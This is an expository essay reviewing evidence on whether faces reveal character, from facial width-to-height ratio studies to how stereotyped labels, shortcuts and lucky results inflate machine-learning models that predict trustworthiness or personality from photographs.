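If faces reveal character, they must do so through some feature. The feature researchers have studied most is the facial width-to-height ratio, which is the width of the face at the cheekbones divided by the height of the upper face, from the brow to the upper lip.

Carré and McCormick measured the width-to-height ratio of the face in 37 male and 51 female students, and the averages were 1.86 for the men and 1.80 for the women. The students then played a computer game in which they pressed a button to earn points worth money. Sometimes they lost a point and believed that another student had stolen it, though the opponent was a program. They could press a different button to take points away from the opponent, which earned them nothing and took time. The researchers counted those presses as aggression. The ratio accounted for 15 per cent of the variation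 in aggression among the men but did not predict aggression among the women.

Carré and McCormick then studied ice hockey, where referees send players off for fighting, elbowing, slashing and similar offences. They measured players' facial width-to-height ratios from photographs on team and sports websites and compared them with the players' penalty minutes per game. The correlation was 0.54 among 21 university players and 0.30 among 112 professionals on Canadian teams. They suggested that the ratio might be an "honest signal" of aggression, like a marking that reliably shows how dangerous an animal is. They also cautioned that aggressive men might tip their heads back, which makes the face look shorter and raises the measured ratio.

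Dozens of studies followed. *Evidence from Meta-Analyses of the Facial Width-to-Height Ratio* (Geniole, Denson and colleagues, 2015), whose authors include Carré and McCormick, combined results from 56 papers. Among men, the ratio correlated at 0.16 with threatening behaviour, which included aggression, cheating and prejudice. Among women, the correlation was 0.04, which was not significant. The ratio correlated more strongly, at 0.46, with how threatening a face looked to observers. A separate meta-analysis, *Men's Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Predicts Aggression* (Haselhuhn, Ormiston and Wong, 2015), also found a small positive relation between the ratio and aggression in men.

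Geniole and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects. This pattern often appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. It might have other causes, but the researchers accept that it may have inflated their estimate.

Geniole and colleagues also left out one conflicting result. *Lack of Support for the Association between Facial Shape and Aggression* (2013), which covers 4,960 people from 94 populations and a group of prisoners in Mexico City, found no meaningful difference between men's and women's facial width-to-height ratios and no sign that more violent groups had higher ones. Geniole and colleagues suspected that poverty, which affects who goes to prison, had distorted the comparison between prisoners and the public. Including the result lowered their overall correlation for both sexes only from 0.13 to 0.12.

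### A sample of 137,163

Kosinski thought that the earlier studies were too small. Half of those he looked at had fewer than 25 participants, and the average was 40. A correlation in a sample of 40 has to reach about 0.31 to pass the usual test of significance. If the true value is 0.16, a study of that size can find a significant link only if, by luck, its correlation comes out about twice the true value. Seven in ten of the studies had only just passed the test.

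His own data came from a Facebook app, myPersonality, whose users took psychological tests and could donate their scores and profile pictures to research. He first used data from 1,692 users to check that software could measure the ratio about as accurately as people do. Then he compared the ratios of 137,163 people with their scores on 55 psychological scales, including intelligence, the Big Five, impulsiveness, sense of fairness and interest in weapons and militarism. The ratio had no substantial correlation with any of them. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the weak correlations often contradicted the theory. People with broader faces described themselves as more trusting, sympathetic and cooperative, and the correlations were stronger in women than in men.

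Defenders of the ratio can object that all 55 scales were self-reports, and an aggressive man may not know that he is aggressive or may not admit it. Carré and McCormick measured what men did, and in their experiment the ratio predicted aggression but a questionnaire on dominance did not. Kosinski agrees that his reliance on self-reports leaves the matter open.

But it has become harder to argue that self-reports hide the link. In Geniole and colleagues' meta-analysis, the correlation among men was 0.17 in studies that observed behaviour and 0.14 in studies that used self-reports. The difference was not significant, although only five samples used self-reports, and it should have been larger if self-reports hid the link. Kleisner, Štěrbová and colleagues also cite a study of football players in which the ratio was unrelated to fouls, yellow cards or red cards.

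*A Case of Evolutionary Mismatch?* surveyed more than 1,000 business executives and collected ratings of them from people who said they knew them well. It found very little evidence that facial width-to-height ratio predicted antisocial tendencies. People expect men with broad or masculine faces to be aggressive, which should have biased the acquaintances' ratings towards showing a link even if none existed. The near absence of a link is therefore stronger evidence against one. The paper suggests that the ratio may have indicated aggression among our distant ancestors and now only misleads observers.

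*Self-reported aggressiveness does not follow facial masculinization in diverse South Asian populations* (Kleisner, Štěrbová and colleagues, 2026) returned to questionnaires but used better photographs and a better measure of face shape. Profile pictures vary in angle and lens, which makes measurements taken from them less precise. One member of the team photographed 1,478 people in sixteen populations, fifteen in South Asia and one in Cabo Verde, with the same lens and from the same distance. Instead of relying on a single ratio, the researchers marked 72 points on the front view of each face and 21 on the side view, then calculated how far each face lay along the line from the average woman's face to the average man's in the same population.

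Participants also answered a standard 29-item questionnaire on physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. After allowing for age and for weight relative to height, the researchers found no reliable relation between a masculine face and aggression in either sex. Populations with more masculine faces were not more aggressive on average either. The researchers defend the questionnaire on the grounds that, in Western samples, its scores correlate at 0.60 with records of physically aggressive acts and at 0.52 with verbal ones. Nobody has checked these correlations in the populations they visited, where assistants read the questions aloud to people who could not read.

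### Weight and height

Body weight may explain the hockey result, since heavier men have wider faces and may do more of the fighting. *How components of facial width to height ratio differently contribute* cites a 2012 study by Deaner and colleagues in which body weight predicted aggression among hockey players and the ratio did not. Geniole and colleagues put the correlation between the ratio and body mass index at 0.31, about twice the ratio's correlation with threatening behaviour. They also note that in several studies the ratio was still linked to behaviour after researchers had allowed for body mass index, so weight may not account for everything.

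Jones, Kordsmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Updating evidence on facial metrics*, argue against correcting for body mass index because it merges height and weight into one number. Using 1,949 photographs from nine collections and five ways of measuring face height, they found that the facial width-to-height ratio was lower in taller people and higher in heavier people. After they allowed for both height and weight, women had slightly higher ratios than men, the reverse of what the testosterone theory predicts. The difference was smaller than the change a different camera lens can produce in the same face.

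Men did have wider faces than women of the same height and weight, by about half a standard deviation. A biological difference may therefore exist in width alone, and dividing by face height obscures it. Kleisner and colleagues write that the ratio's supposed effects often disappear when researchers enter width and height into their calculations separately, and they want researchers to stop using it.

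Even the ratio's influence on observers now looks less certain. *Is facial width-to-height ratio reliably associated with social inferences?* (2021) reanalyses judgements by 11,481 people in eleven world regions. For the 60 male faces, the ratio was not reliably related to ratings of any of the thirteen traits. For the 60 female faces, higher ratios were associated with lower ratings on eight traits, including trustworthiness and intelligence, although the theory was about men. In a larger set of 597 faces, men with higher ratios were rated as meaner and more aggressive, which partly supports the older finding.

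### From the photograph to the meeting

Experiments on single photographs leave out most of what people notice about one another. In *Do Social Judgements Made From Facial Photographs Predict Those Made In-Person?*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared judgements from photographs with judgements from real meetings. Nearly 700 students at the University of Queensland took part in speed dating, talking to each partner for three minutes and then rating that partner on eleven traits. The researchers photographed every student with a neutral expression against a blank wall. Several hundred people at the University of Stirling, who had never met the students, later rated these photographs, each person judging one trait.

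For physical traits, the two sets of ratings matched fairly well. Photograph ratings accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how attractive a student seemed in person and 9 per cent in how athletic. This suggests that a standardised photograph captures something lasting about a person's looks, even though Jenkins and colleagues had found that attractiveness varies widely between pictures of the same person. For character, the match was weak or absent. Photograph ratings accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in how intelligent men and women seemed and how creative men seemed, and 2 to 3 per cent in how confident and extraverted women seemed. They did not significantly predict how kind, ambitious, anxious, funny or organised a student seemed. Three minutes of conversation may be enough to replace most of a first impression, which would weaken the theory that people grow into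 their faces because others keep treating them according to their looks.

Even where the ratings agreed, both groups may have been wrong. The raters in Stirling and the men at the speed dating saw the same face, so a shy woman whose mouth naturally turns up at the corners could seem outgoing to both. Ratings of attractiveness and extraversion correlated at 0.57 in the photographs of women, so both groups may also have mistaken attractiveness for extraversion.

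Lee and colleagues say they did not test accuracy. If people could read character from faces, their judgements from photographs and in person should agree, because both would be close to the truth. But the judgements could also agree without being accurate.

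## How do the faults of a label pass into a model?

Suppose a stranger looks at a photograph of a man and rates his honesty from one to nine. Several things go into that number, and an equation can separate them:

rating = w × T + S + L + e

T is the man's real honesty, and the weight w is how strongly it affects what strangers see. If faces reveal nothing about honesty, w is zero. S is the stereotype raters share, such as taking a down-turned mouth for ill will. L is this rater's own leaning, which includes her general generosity and her liking for faces of this kind. The last term, e, is noise, such as a slip of the mouse.

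*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of height to explain what averaging can do about errors like these. If someone measures a friend repeatedly, some readings will be a little high and others a little low, and their average will approach the friend's true height. That works only if the ruler has no bias. If its first two centimetres have snapped off, every reading is two centimetres too high, and so is the average of any number of readings.

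With faces, L and e differ from rater to rater, so they mostly cancel. The shared stereotype acts like the snapped ruler. If thirty raters all mistake a down-turned mouth for ill will, their average contains the mistake at full strength. In the terms that *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) takes from measurement theory, random errors are a matter of reliability and systematic errors a matter of validity. (A leaning that the whole panel shares survives averaging too, so raters from a single social group add that group's leanings to S.)

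### A worked example

Imagine that any two raters' scores for a set of faces correlate at 0.20. The Spearman-Brown formula, which is the equation given earlier for alpha, predicts the reliability of an average over thirty raters:

30 × 0.20 / (1 + 29 × 0.20) = 6 / 6.8 = 0.88

Enough raters will produce high reliability on almost any question, though most researchers would be content with 0.88. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) asked ten students how much strangers in photographs looked like the students' own parents. The answers of two students correlated at only 0.08 on average, yet the averaged answers of eighty such raters would have a reliability of about 0.87.

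Now a developer trains a network on the thirty-rater averages. On new faces, its predictions correlate at 0.80 with the average ratings. Suppose also that those ratings correlate at 0.14 with people's actual trustworthiness, the figure from Foo and colleagues' meta-analysis. The model's correlation with actual trustworthiness is then

0.80 × 0.14 = 0.11

and squaring 0.11 gives about 1 per cent of the variance. The developer can truthfully advertise the 0.80.

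The multiplication assumes that, among people with the same average rating, the model's score gives no further clue to who is trustworthy. The two correlations alone allow any correlation between the model's score and the trait from −0.48 to 0.71. The network might, for example, happen to respond to a real sign of trustworthiness that raters overlook. But nothing in the training pushes it towards such a sign, since it improves only by matching the raters. A developer who believes that the model does better than 0.11 would have to show it by measuring trustworthiness some other way.

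The thirty-rater average still contains a little noise, which the network cannot learn. Correcting for this slightly favours the model, raising 0.11 to about 0.13.

More raters would hardly help. On the same figures, one rater's scores correlate with the trait at about 0.07, the average of thirty at 0.14 and the average of three hundred at just under 0.15, the limit for any number of raters. More photographs would help the network match the raters' shared stereotype, but even a perfect match would correlate with the trait at only 0.15.

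### Why the test set misses the fault

Developers test a model on faces it has not seen. If the same kind of raters labelled those faces, the test labels contain the same stereotype. A perfect detector of trustworthiness would do badly on this test, because its scores would correlate with the ratings at only 0.14. A developer would reject it in favour of the network that scored 0.80.

Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists concentrate on this kind of out-of-sample prediction, while social scientists also check what they call "construct validity". One way to check it is to compare the measurement with something related to the trait that wasn't used to make the label. They describe an American case in which this worked. Hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care, and the software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients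 had often had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the predictions with records of patients' health and found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, which a test of how well the software predicted costs would not have shown. Only 18 per cent of the patients the software picked were Black.

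Other checks are easier for a flawed model to pass. Developers can compare a new model with an existing one, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. Two trustworthiness models trained on ratings from different panels will agree if the panels share a stereotype. Developers can also judge whether the results seem plausible, but a developer who shares the stereotype will find them plausible. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* prints a portrait that an algorithm scored as untrustworthy next to drawings from an early twentieth-century physiognomy guide.

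Scores for different traits should also differ as much as the traits do. Chen and colleagues mapped which parts of the face affected their personality model's output. The eyes, nose and mouth dominated, and the maps for most pairs of traits correlated above 0.90. The model may have learned one general impression that it outputs under several names, or the maps may be similar only because every judgement of a face depends on the eyes, nose and mouth. The maps cannot show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues say that the maps show how the predictor works and do not imply a link between appearance and real personality.

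### Self-reports

Questionnaire labels are distorted by how respondents answer rather than by strangers' stereotypes. Averaging over many questions cancels out careless answers, but not a respondent's tendency to choose flattering ones. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites by Toma and colleagues, in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Because this error varies with sex, which is visible in a photograph, a network trained on the stated heights would learn the exaggeration along with the height.

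If a person's habit of answering in a certain way doesn't affect their picture, it only adds noise and makes the model less accurate. But if the same habit shapes both the answers and the picture, the model can learn to detect the habit. For example, a man who wants to make a good impression may tick "I am always prepared" and also upload his most flattering portrait.

The trait itself can affect the picture too, for instance if outgoing people take more trouble over their selfies. A 2018 review, *First Impressions: A Survey on Vision-Based Apparent Personality Trait Analysis*, describes a study by Guntuku and colleagues that predicted people's personalities from cues in their selfies, including age, gender and signs of image editing. The study used only 123 images, so it is weak evidence about any single cue. But a model that relies on signs of editing is using what a person did to the photograph,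 not their face.

### When the face causes the outcome

Outcome labels can also contain stereotypes, although they look safer because they record events rather than opinions. When a stereotype about a person's face has influenced a judge's or an employer's decision, the model is trained on that stereotype as ground truth.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, measured how strong such a pattern can be. They studied American judges deciding whether defendants should wait for trial in jail, which by law should depend on the defendant's risk. The judges jailed 23.3 per cent. The researchers trained a network to predict these decisions from the mug shot alone. Given one jailed and one released defendant at random, it gave the jailed one the higher score 62.5 per cent of the time (a measure called the AUC), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.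 A model that also had the charge, prior record, age and sex reached 78.0 per cent. The quarter of defendants with the highest face scores had a detention rate 20.4 percentage points above that of the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

The researchers state clearly that their model predicts the judge's decision, not the defendant's behavior. But someone with the same photographs and records could have presented it as a detector of dangerous people.

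Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the face score predicted rearrest only about half as strongly as it would have to if risk were the judges' only reason for responding to it. From the way judges reacted to predicted risk in general, they calculated that a one-unit rise in the face score would have to go with a rise of 1.14 in rearrest. The actual figure was 0.61.

This is not conclusive, because only released defendants can be rearrested. For the full group to reach 1.14, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among the jailed as among the released, which the researchers consider implausible. They tentatively attribute the judges' use of the face to error. Even the 0.61 may overstate what faces reveal about crime, because police officers choose whom to arrest and may react to the same faces as judges do.

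The researchers then altered synthetic mug shots to raise or lower the network's score and asked volunteers to describe the difference. The volunteers often described faces as well-groomed or heavy-faced, and judges released both kinds of defendant more often. In a further experiment, volunteers played the judge, using criminal records and randomly altered mug shots, and they jailed the less groomed and thinner-faced versions more often. Because the alterations were random, the experiment shows that appearance alone can change a decision, though the volunteers were not judges.

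Other claims of this kind have held up less well. Wilson and Rule (2015), in *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, reported that among 742 convicted murderers in Florida, those with less trustworthy faces were more likely to have received death sentences than life sentences. They found the same link among people sentenced to death and later exonerated. Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried to repeat the finding with the original pictures, then with several pictures of each person, then with more people. They found little support for it in each case, and the ratings depended on which picture they used. Researchers therefore need to measure the contamination of an outcome label for each kind of decision, even when bias among judges seems plausible.

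Arrest records are faulty labels even when nobody's reaction to a face influenced them. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition counts false arrests and omits crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing COMPAS with another program that also learned from arrests would not reveal the problem.

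### Shortcuts

A model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the usual test but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing because it had learned to classify them by position.

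Larger networks do this with photographs. One recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on a cow at the beach. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

A model trained on faces can learn differences in background, camera or lighting instead of the trait it is meant to detect. Andrews and colleagues describe a program that sorted faces into "normal", "drug addict", "autistic" and "criminal" with 89.5 per cent accuracy. They think its makers probably used whatever images a web search returned for each word. All the sample pictures of autistic people showed someone with a chromosomal disorder, which is a different condition. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, the "normal" samples were studio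 photographs of models, while the "drug addict" samples were mug shots, including one of the golfer Tiger Woods. A program can tell these two groups apart by the type of photograph without learning anything about addiction.

Group membership is a harder shortcut to remove, because a face shows sex and age and often suggests ethnic background. Geirhos and colleagues mention an Amazon hiring tool that learned to prefer men from past hiring decisions. Deleting applicants' names did not help, since the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

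Age can make a facial measurement appear related to a personality trait. In *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies* (2017), the Facebook study described earlier, Kosinski found in his smaller sample that men with higher ratios rated themselves slightly more conscientious, with a correlation of 0.090. Older men had higher ratios and rated themselves more conscientious, and when he controlled for age the correlation fell to 0.060.

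Adding photographs rarely removes a shortcut. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a model can rely on the grass whether it sees a thousand photographs or a million. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training set, such as cows on beaches, but they note that such a test needs a clear intended solution. The solution is clear for cows because people can recognise a cow anywhere. Nobody knows what honesty should look like once the lighting, clothes and age are the same for everyone, so researchers can rule out shortcuts one at a time but never be sure they have found them all.

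### Lucky results

Some successes come from testing many traits on few faces. The McGill Office for Science and Society describes a program that tries to predict 18 personality factors from small sets of photographs and does well on a couple of them by luck. A program that tosses a coin for each of 40 photographs has about a 1 in 25 chance of getting 65 per cent or more right. If it does this for 18 unrelated traits, it is slightly more likely than not to reach 65 per cent on at least one. With 4,000 photographs for each trait, it would practically never reach that score.

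Kosinski's study is an example of honest reporting of many tests. A few hundred of his participants had answered a longer questionnaire that divides the Big Five into thirty narrower traits. He tested the correlation between each trait and the width-to-height ratio separately for men and women, sixty correlations in all. About three should pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and one did. Men with higher ratios described themselves as more adventurous. Among women the relation ran the other way and was not significant. If a researcher had published only the result for men, it would have looked like a new discovery.

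Testing on new faces protects against luck only if researchers do it once. If they try twenty versions of a network and report the best test score, luck again inflates the result. Very small tests offer little protection in any case. Andrews and colleagues cite a system for detecting lies in remote job interviews that achieved high accuracy on its four participants.

### What a successful prediction is evidence for

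Andrews, Smart and Birhane also respond to the argument that a model must be detecting something real if it makes correct predictions about people whose faces it wasn't trained on. They accept that many models do predict labels on new images, and that this requires a robust pattern in the data, but they dispute what researchers say the pattern means.

Some patterns exist in the world, and others come from how the data was collected, as with the mug shots. Each real pattern also has several possible causes. Andrews and colleagues complain that researchers pick one cause, usually biological, without ruling out the others, and that none of the studies they examined had established construct validity. They blame the belief, already held by Galton, that enough data can replace theory. In *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), Andrews argues that machine learning needs theory because no method can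 generalise from examples without assumptions.

They go further and say that a program trained on labels simply predicts "the judgment of the labeler". This is true of ratings and largely true of convictions. It is less true of missed loan payments, because whether the money arrived is a matter of fact, though a lender can help cause a default by charging some customers more.

The defence is partly right, as Andrews and colleagues acknowledge. Kachur and colleagues tested their model on enough new people to make luck an unlikely explanation, so their photographs contained some information about how people had answered the questionnaire. Kachur and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effects of the face from those of the photography, but they also wrote of a potential biological basis. Andrews and colleagues reply that only direct evidence of a biological mechanism could support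 that. This seems too strict for more modest claims. Photographing everyone with the same camera and comparing people of the same age would narrow the possible explanations a good deal, even if nobody found a responsible gene or hormone.

Andrews and colleagues argue that acting on a prediction amounts to accepting a causal explanation of it, so the source of the information matters even to someone who only wants predictions. An employer who rejects an applicant for a low conscientiousness score is assuming that the score reflects how she would work. If it reflects the quality of her phone's camera, he may have rejected a good worker because her phone is old, and the next applicant can raise his score by borrowing a better one.

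## What do models trained on human impressions learn?

A developer who sets out to predict impressions, and says so, avoids the worst problem with rating labels, because strangers' ratings are the correct labels for who looks honest to strangers. The model may still have learned a different impression from the one its makers name, or it may depend on things in the photograph that have little to do with the face.

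### Borrowing a network

Few collections of rated faces are large enough to train a neural network from nothing, so researchers usually borrow one that already does another job. Keles and colleagues started with 183 studio portraits of white men and women with neutral expressions, from a widely used collection called the Chicago Face Database. Volunteers had rated every portrait on attributes such as trustworthy, dominant and happy, and the average ratings served as labels. A face-recognition network, which had learned to tell about 7,500 people apart, turned each portrait into 128 numbers, called features. The researchers left the network as it was and fitted a linear regression on top of it:

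predicted rating = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₂₈f₁₂₈

Here b is a constant, each f is a feature of the face, and each weight w sets how much that feature raises or lowers the rating. The regression finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the raters' averages. Each of the fourteen attributes has its own weights.

With 128 weights and only 183 faces, an ordinary regression can fit the accidents of those particular faces. Keles and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimises

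(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalizes large weights, so a feature gets a large weight only if that improves the predictions enough. To set the strength of the penalty, λ, the researchers repeatedly held out a fifth of the portraits and chose the value that gave the best predictions for them. On new faces, the predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.55 with the penalty and at only 0.24 without it.

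The new faces came from four other collections, rated by different people. Two contained studio portraits, one contained computer-generated faces, and one contained ordinary Facebook photographs with varied poses, expressions and backgrounds. The researchers also tried features from a network trained to recognise objects, which reached an average correlation of 0.43, and thirty facial measurements, such as eye size and nose width, which reached 0.38. The measurements explained nothing beyond what the networks' features explained.

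On one collection of studio portraits, the face network and the object network explained almost the same amount of variation in the ratings. The researchers then removed the colour, cut away the hair or evened out the brightness, changes they expected to matter little to human raters. The face network's accuracy fell by 0.05 and the object network's by 0.28, with large drops for "trustworthy" and "criminal". The object network had been relying partly on hair and lighting, which a developer who tested it only on tidy portraits would have had little reason to suspect.

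These results show that a photograph contains much of what raters respond to, and that a network with no training on impressions can detect it. Keles and colleagues say they did not predict anything about the people pictured. They used only white faces, so the accuracy may not hold for other faces.

### Which impression did the model learn?

The researchers then checked each model against ratings it had not been trained on. The femininity model also predicted how aggressive, competent, happy or criminal a new face looked to raters. The trustworthiness model predicted ratings of femininity and criminality better than it predicted ratings of trustworthiness.

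A model trained to predict one trait rating can end up measuring a different trait, because people's judgements of faces mostly vary along a few dimensions, such as valence and dominance. If raters tend to judge masculine-looking faces as more criminal, a regression trained on criminality ratings can predict them by measuring masculinity. Testing it on new faces won't reveal this, because the two ratings are correlated in those faces too.

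Keles and colleagues looked for the impression that linked the others most strongly. They took one model's predictions, removed whatever a second model could account for, and checked how much the remainder still predicted. The linking impression was trustworthiness in neutral research portraits, masculinity or femininity in computer-generated faces, and attractiveness in Facebook pictures. A score sold as "trustworthiness" might therefore reflect different impressions depending on where the customer's photographs came from. The researchers recommend testing for other, correlated judgements before deciding what a model has learned. This takes little effort, and a buyer could reasonably ask for it.

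### A million judgements of invented people

Peterson and colleagues dealt with the shortage of ratings by buying about a million judgements covering 34 attributes. Wolfe and colleagues estimate that these cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The faces came from StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures of people who do not exist. It builds each face from a list of numbers. Researchers who know how those numbers relate to ratings can shift the numbers in the direction that raises the predicted rating and generate the face again. Peterson and colleagues used this method to alter a face so that the average American would find it more trustworthy, for example.

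An edited face shows which features raise a model's trustworthiness rating, which a correlation cannot show. But the edit does not isolate trustworthiness from other traits. Peterson and colleagues found that impressions vary with demographic traits, as ratings of cuteness do with age, so making a face "cuter" may mostly make it younger.

As in other rating studies, people agreed more about visible attributes such as age and gender than about how trustworthy, intelligent or electable a person looked. The averages describe only the impressions of American online workers.

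### Exaggerated faces

Some researchers save work by generating their training faces with software. The software shifts a generated face by set amounts towards the features that raters associate with a trait, as Oosterhof and Todorov did with trustworthiness. The size of the shift can then serve as the label, so nobody needs to rate every version.

A model trained on these faces can seem far more accurate than it is. Researchers fitted a regression to the features of a face-recognition network in this way, and its predictions correlated at 0.99 with the labels of exaggerated faces. On 300 faces the software generated at random, without exaggeration, the average correlation with people's ratings was only 0.32. Human raters agreed well about the random faces, so there was a shared judgment to predict. The model also failed to match people's ratings of how competent real American politicians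 looked.

The 0.99 is probably due in large part to the design of the test. The exaggerated set contained many versions of only 75 faces, and the researchers shuffled them all before dividing them for training and testing. A face in the test set would therefore usually have had near-copies in the training set, altered slightly more or slightly less. The model had to estimate how much the software had altered each face, which is much easier than predicting the impression a new face will make.

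### Five centuries of portraits

In 2020 Lou Safra, Coralie Chevallier, Julie Grèzes and Nicolas Baumard applied a model trained on exaggerated faces to European portraits dated from 1500 to 2000. Their program detected facial action units, which are standard movements such as raising the corners of the mouth, and converted them into a trustworthiness score. They reported that the scores rose over time and linked the rise to falling violence and the spread of democratic values.

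Rory Spanton and Olivia Guest replied in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, objecting first to Safra and colleagues' conclusion that the results were "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust". A program trained on impressions can at most show that the people in later portraits look more trustworthy to modern viewers, not whether Europeans had begun to trust one another. Safra and colleagues later added a note to their online materials saying that the algorithm rates only perceived trustworthiness. Spanton and Guest accept that this was an attempt to clarify, but think the article itself remains ambiguous.

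They also found the statistics weak. The article offered no main analysis to support the link with violence. The link with democratic values was not significant in one of the two sets of portraits, and in the other it disappeared once the researchers controlled for time. The second failure is serious because any two things that rise over five centuries will be correlated.

On photographs of real people, the program's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance. Safra and colleagues could argue that a poor measure of any one portrait can still reveal a trend across thousands, because random errors cancel. That works only if the errors are unrelated to the portraits' dates. Fashions in posing and painting changed a great deal between 1500 and 2000, and if painters came to draw mouths differently, the program would record the new style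 as a rise in trustworthiness.

Spanton and Guest add that the training faces were all white and that the raters were mostly from rich Western countries. The sitters in old portraits were mainly wealthy white men, so they poorly represent the population whose trust was supposed to have grown. Tudor viewers might also have judged the same faces differently.

Spanton and Guest consider physiognomy an arguably greater problem, though that charge is harder to judge. Physiognomy in the strict sense excludes passing expressions, so a program that detects smiles does not qualify. However, the program was trained on generated faces with no intended expression, so it may respond to a mouth that turns up at rest as it would to a smile. Spanton and Guest's broader worry, that someone could use a similar program on living people, does not depend on the definition.

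### "Apparent personality"

Computer scientists call the prediction of personality impressions "apparent personality recognition", where "apparent" means that the labels are other people's opinions. A standard dataset, ChaLearn First Impressions, contains about 10,000 fifteen-second clips, each showing one person speaking, with Big Five scores from crowd workers. A model trained on it can use the speaker's voice, words and gestures as well as the face, so good performance on these clips doesn't show much about how well it could predict impressions from the face alone.

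Chen and colleagues trained a Myers-Briggs model, GlanceFace, on 568,675 pictures of 3,092 people, with everything except the face removed. The model classifies each face on four either-or scales (introvert or extravert, sensing or intuition, feeling or thinking, and judging or perceiving), which combine into the sixteen types. The labels came from votes on the Personality Database. The researchers gave more weight to people with many votes and lopsided results. They left a person out of the training for any scale on which neither side had more than 75 per cent of the votes.

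When the predictions for all of a person's pictures were combined, GlanceFace identified the correct type for 26.4 per cent of 216 test subjects. A plain face-recognition network trained on the same pictures was correct for 19.0 per cent. Random guessing among the sixteen types would be correct 6.25 per cent of the time, but that baseline is too low because the types are not equally common.

On the sensing or intuition scale, GlanceFace was right for 76.9 per cent of people. Chen and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of a category's members that a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct. The accuracies and F1 scores of the models they tested imply that at least 153 of the 216 people were on the same side of this scale, so a program that always named that side would have been right at least 71 per cent of the time. For judging or perceiving, the same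 calculation gives at least 65 per cent, against GlanceFace's 73.2. The model has learned something about the votes, but much less than the headline accuracy suggests.

GlanceFace's accuracy may not come from facial structure. Part of its input comes from a general vision-language model whose training pictures may have included some of the same celebrities. If so, that input could contain some information about a person's identity or occupation. The accuracy might also reflect differences in how voters type men and women.

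Chen and colleagues warn that the predicted traits are impressions and "should not be used for high-stakes decisions". They ask for consent, fairness checks and human oversight. The stakes are lower for the social robots they have in mind, but such a robot would still treat a person according to a stranger's stereotype of their face, probably without the person ever knowing.

### Impressions that nobody labelled

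Vision-language models can pick up impressions of faces without being trained on ratings. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in CLIP, using the faces that Peterson's team had collected ratings for. They measured how much better CLIP matched each face to a phrase than to the phrase's opposite, then correlated the results with the average human ratings. They avoided phrases with "not" because CLIP often ignores negation.

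One study compared models trained on web datasets of three sizes. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings for five of the 34 attributes.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 407 million pairs | 2.32 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

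The figures for trustworthiness fit Wolfe and colleagues' finding that models needed the largest dataset to match human impressions of less visible traits. The figures for sexuality, which they also classed as less visible, rose more gradually. The models' impressions of intelligence were as human-like after training on 407 million pairs as on 2.32 billion, and for alertness, models trained on more data agreed less with human opinion. Even the nine largest models matched human ratings of trustworthiness only moderately, and their results varied a good deal.

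Dataset size mattered less than how much people agreed. Across the 34 attributes, CLIP matched the ratings best where raters had agreed most, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 depending on the model family. The number of parameters in a model made no detectable difference. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the more widely society shares a bias, the more strongly CLIP learns it.

That is plausible, since a stereotype has to recur in many captions before a model can learn it. But raters also agree most about things they can see, such as hair colour and age, which are easy for both people and software to judge. It would be odd to call those judgements biased. Low agreement also leaves more noise in the average ratings, which lowers the correlation any model can reach. The pattern across attributes therefore has three causes. The rise for trustworthiness is better evidence of a learned stereotype,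 because only the training data changed.

CLIP is also part of several image generators, so the impressions it has learned can affect the pictures they produce. Wolfe and colleagues prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion for portraits of people with each attribute and scored the results with a model fitted to human ratings. When prompted for attractive people, one version, SDXL-Turbo, almost always produced portraits that the scoring model classed as attractive, but it did very badly with "trustworthy". Its pictures of White people scored as more dominant, electable, attractive and happy than its pictures of Black people, which scored as heavier and more liberal. The study used only 25 pictures per prompt, though many of the differences were large.

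### Chatbots as raters

In *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the 120 faces on the thirteen traits from the eleven-region test of the valence and dominance model, using the same instructions. All three chatbots met that test's criteria for both dimensions. Trustworthiness ratings were closely tied to the first dimension and dominance ratings to the second.

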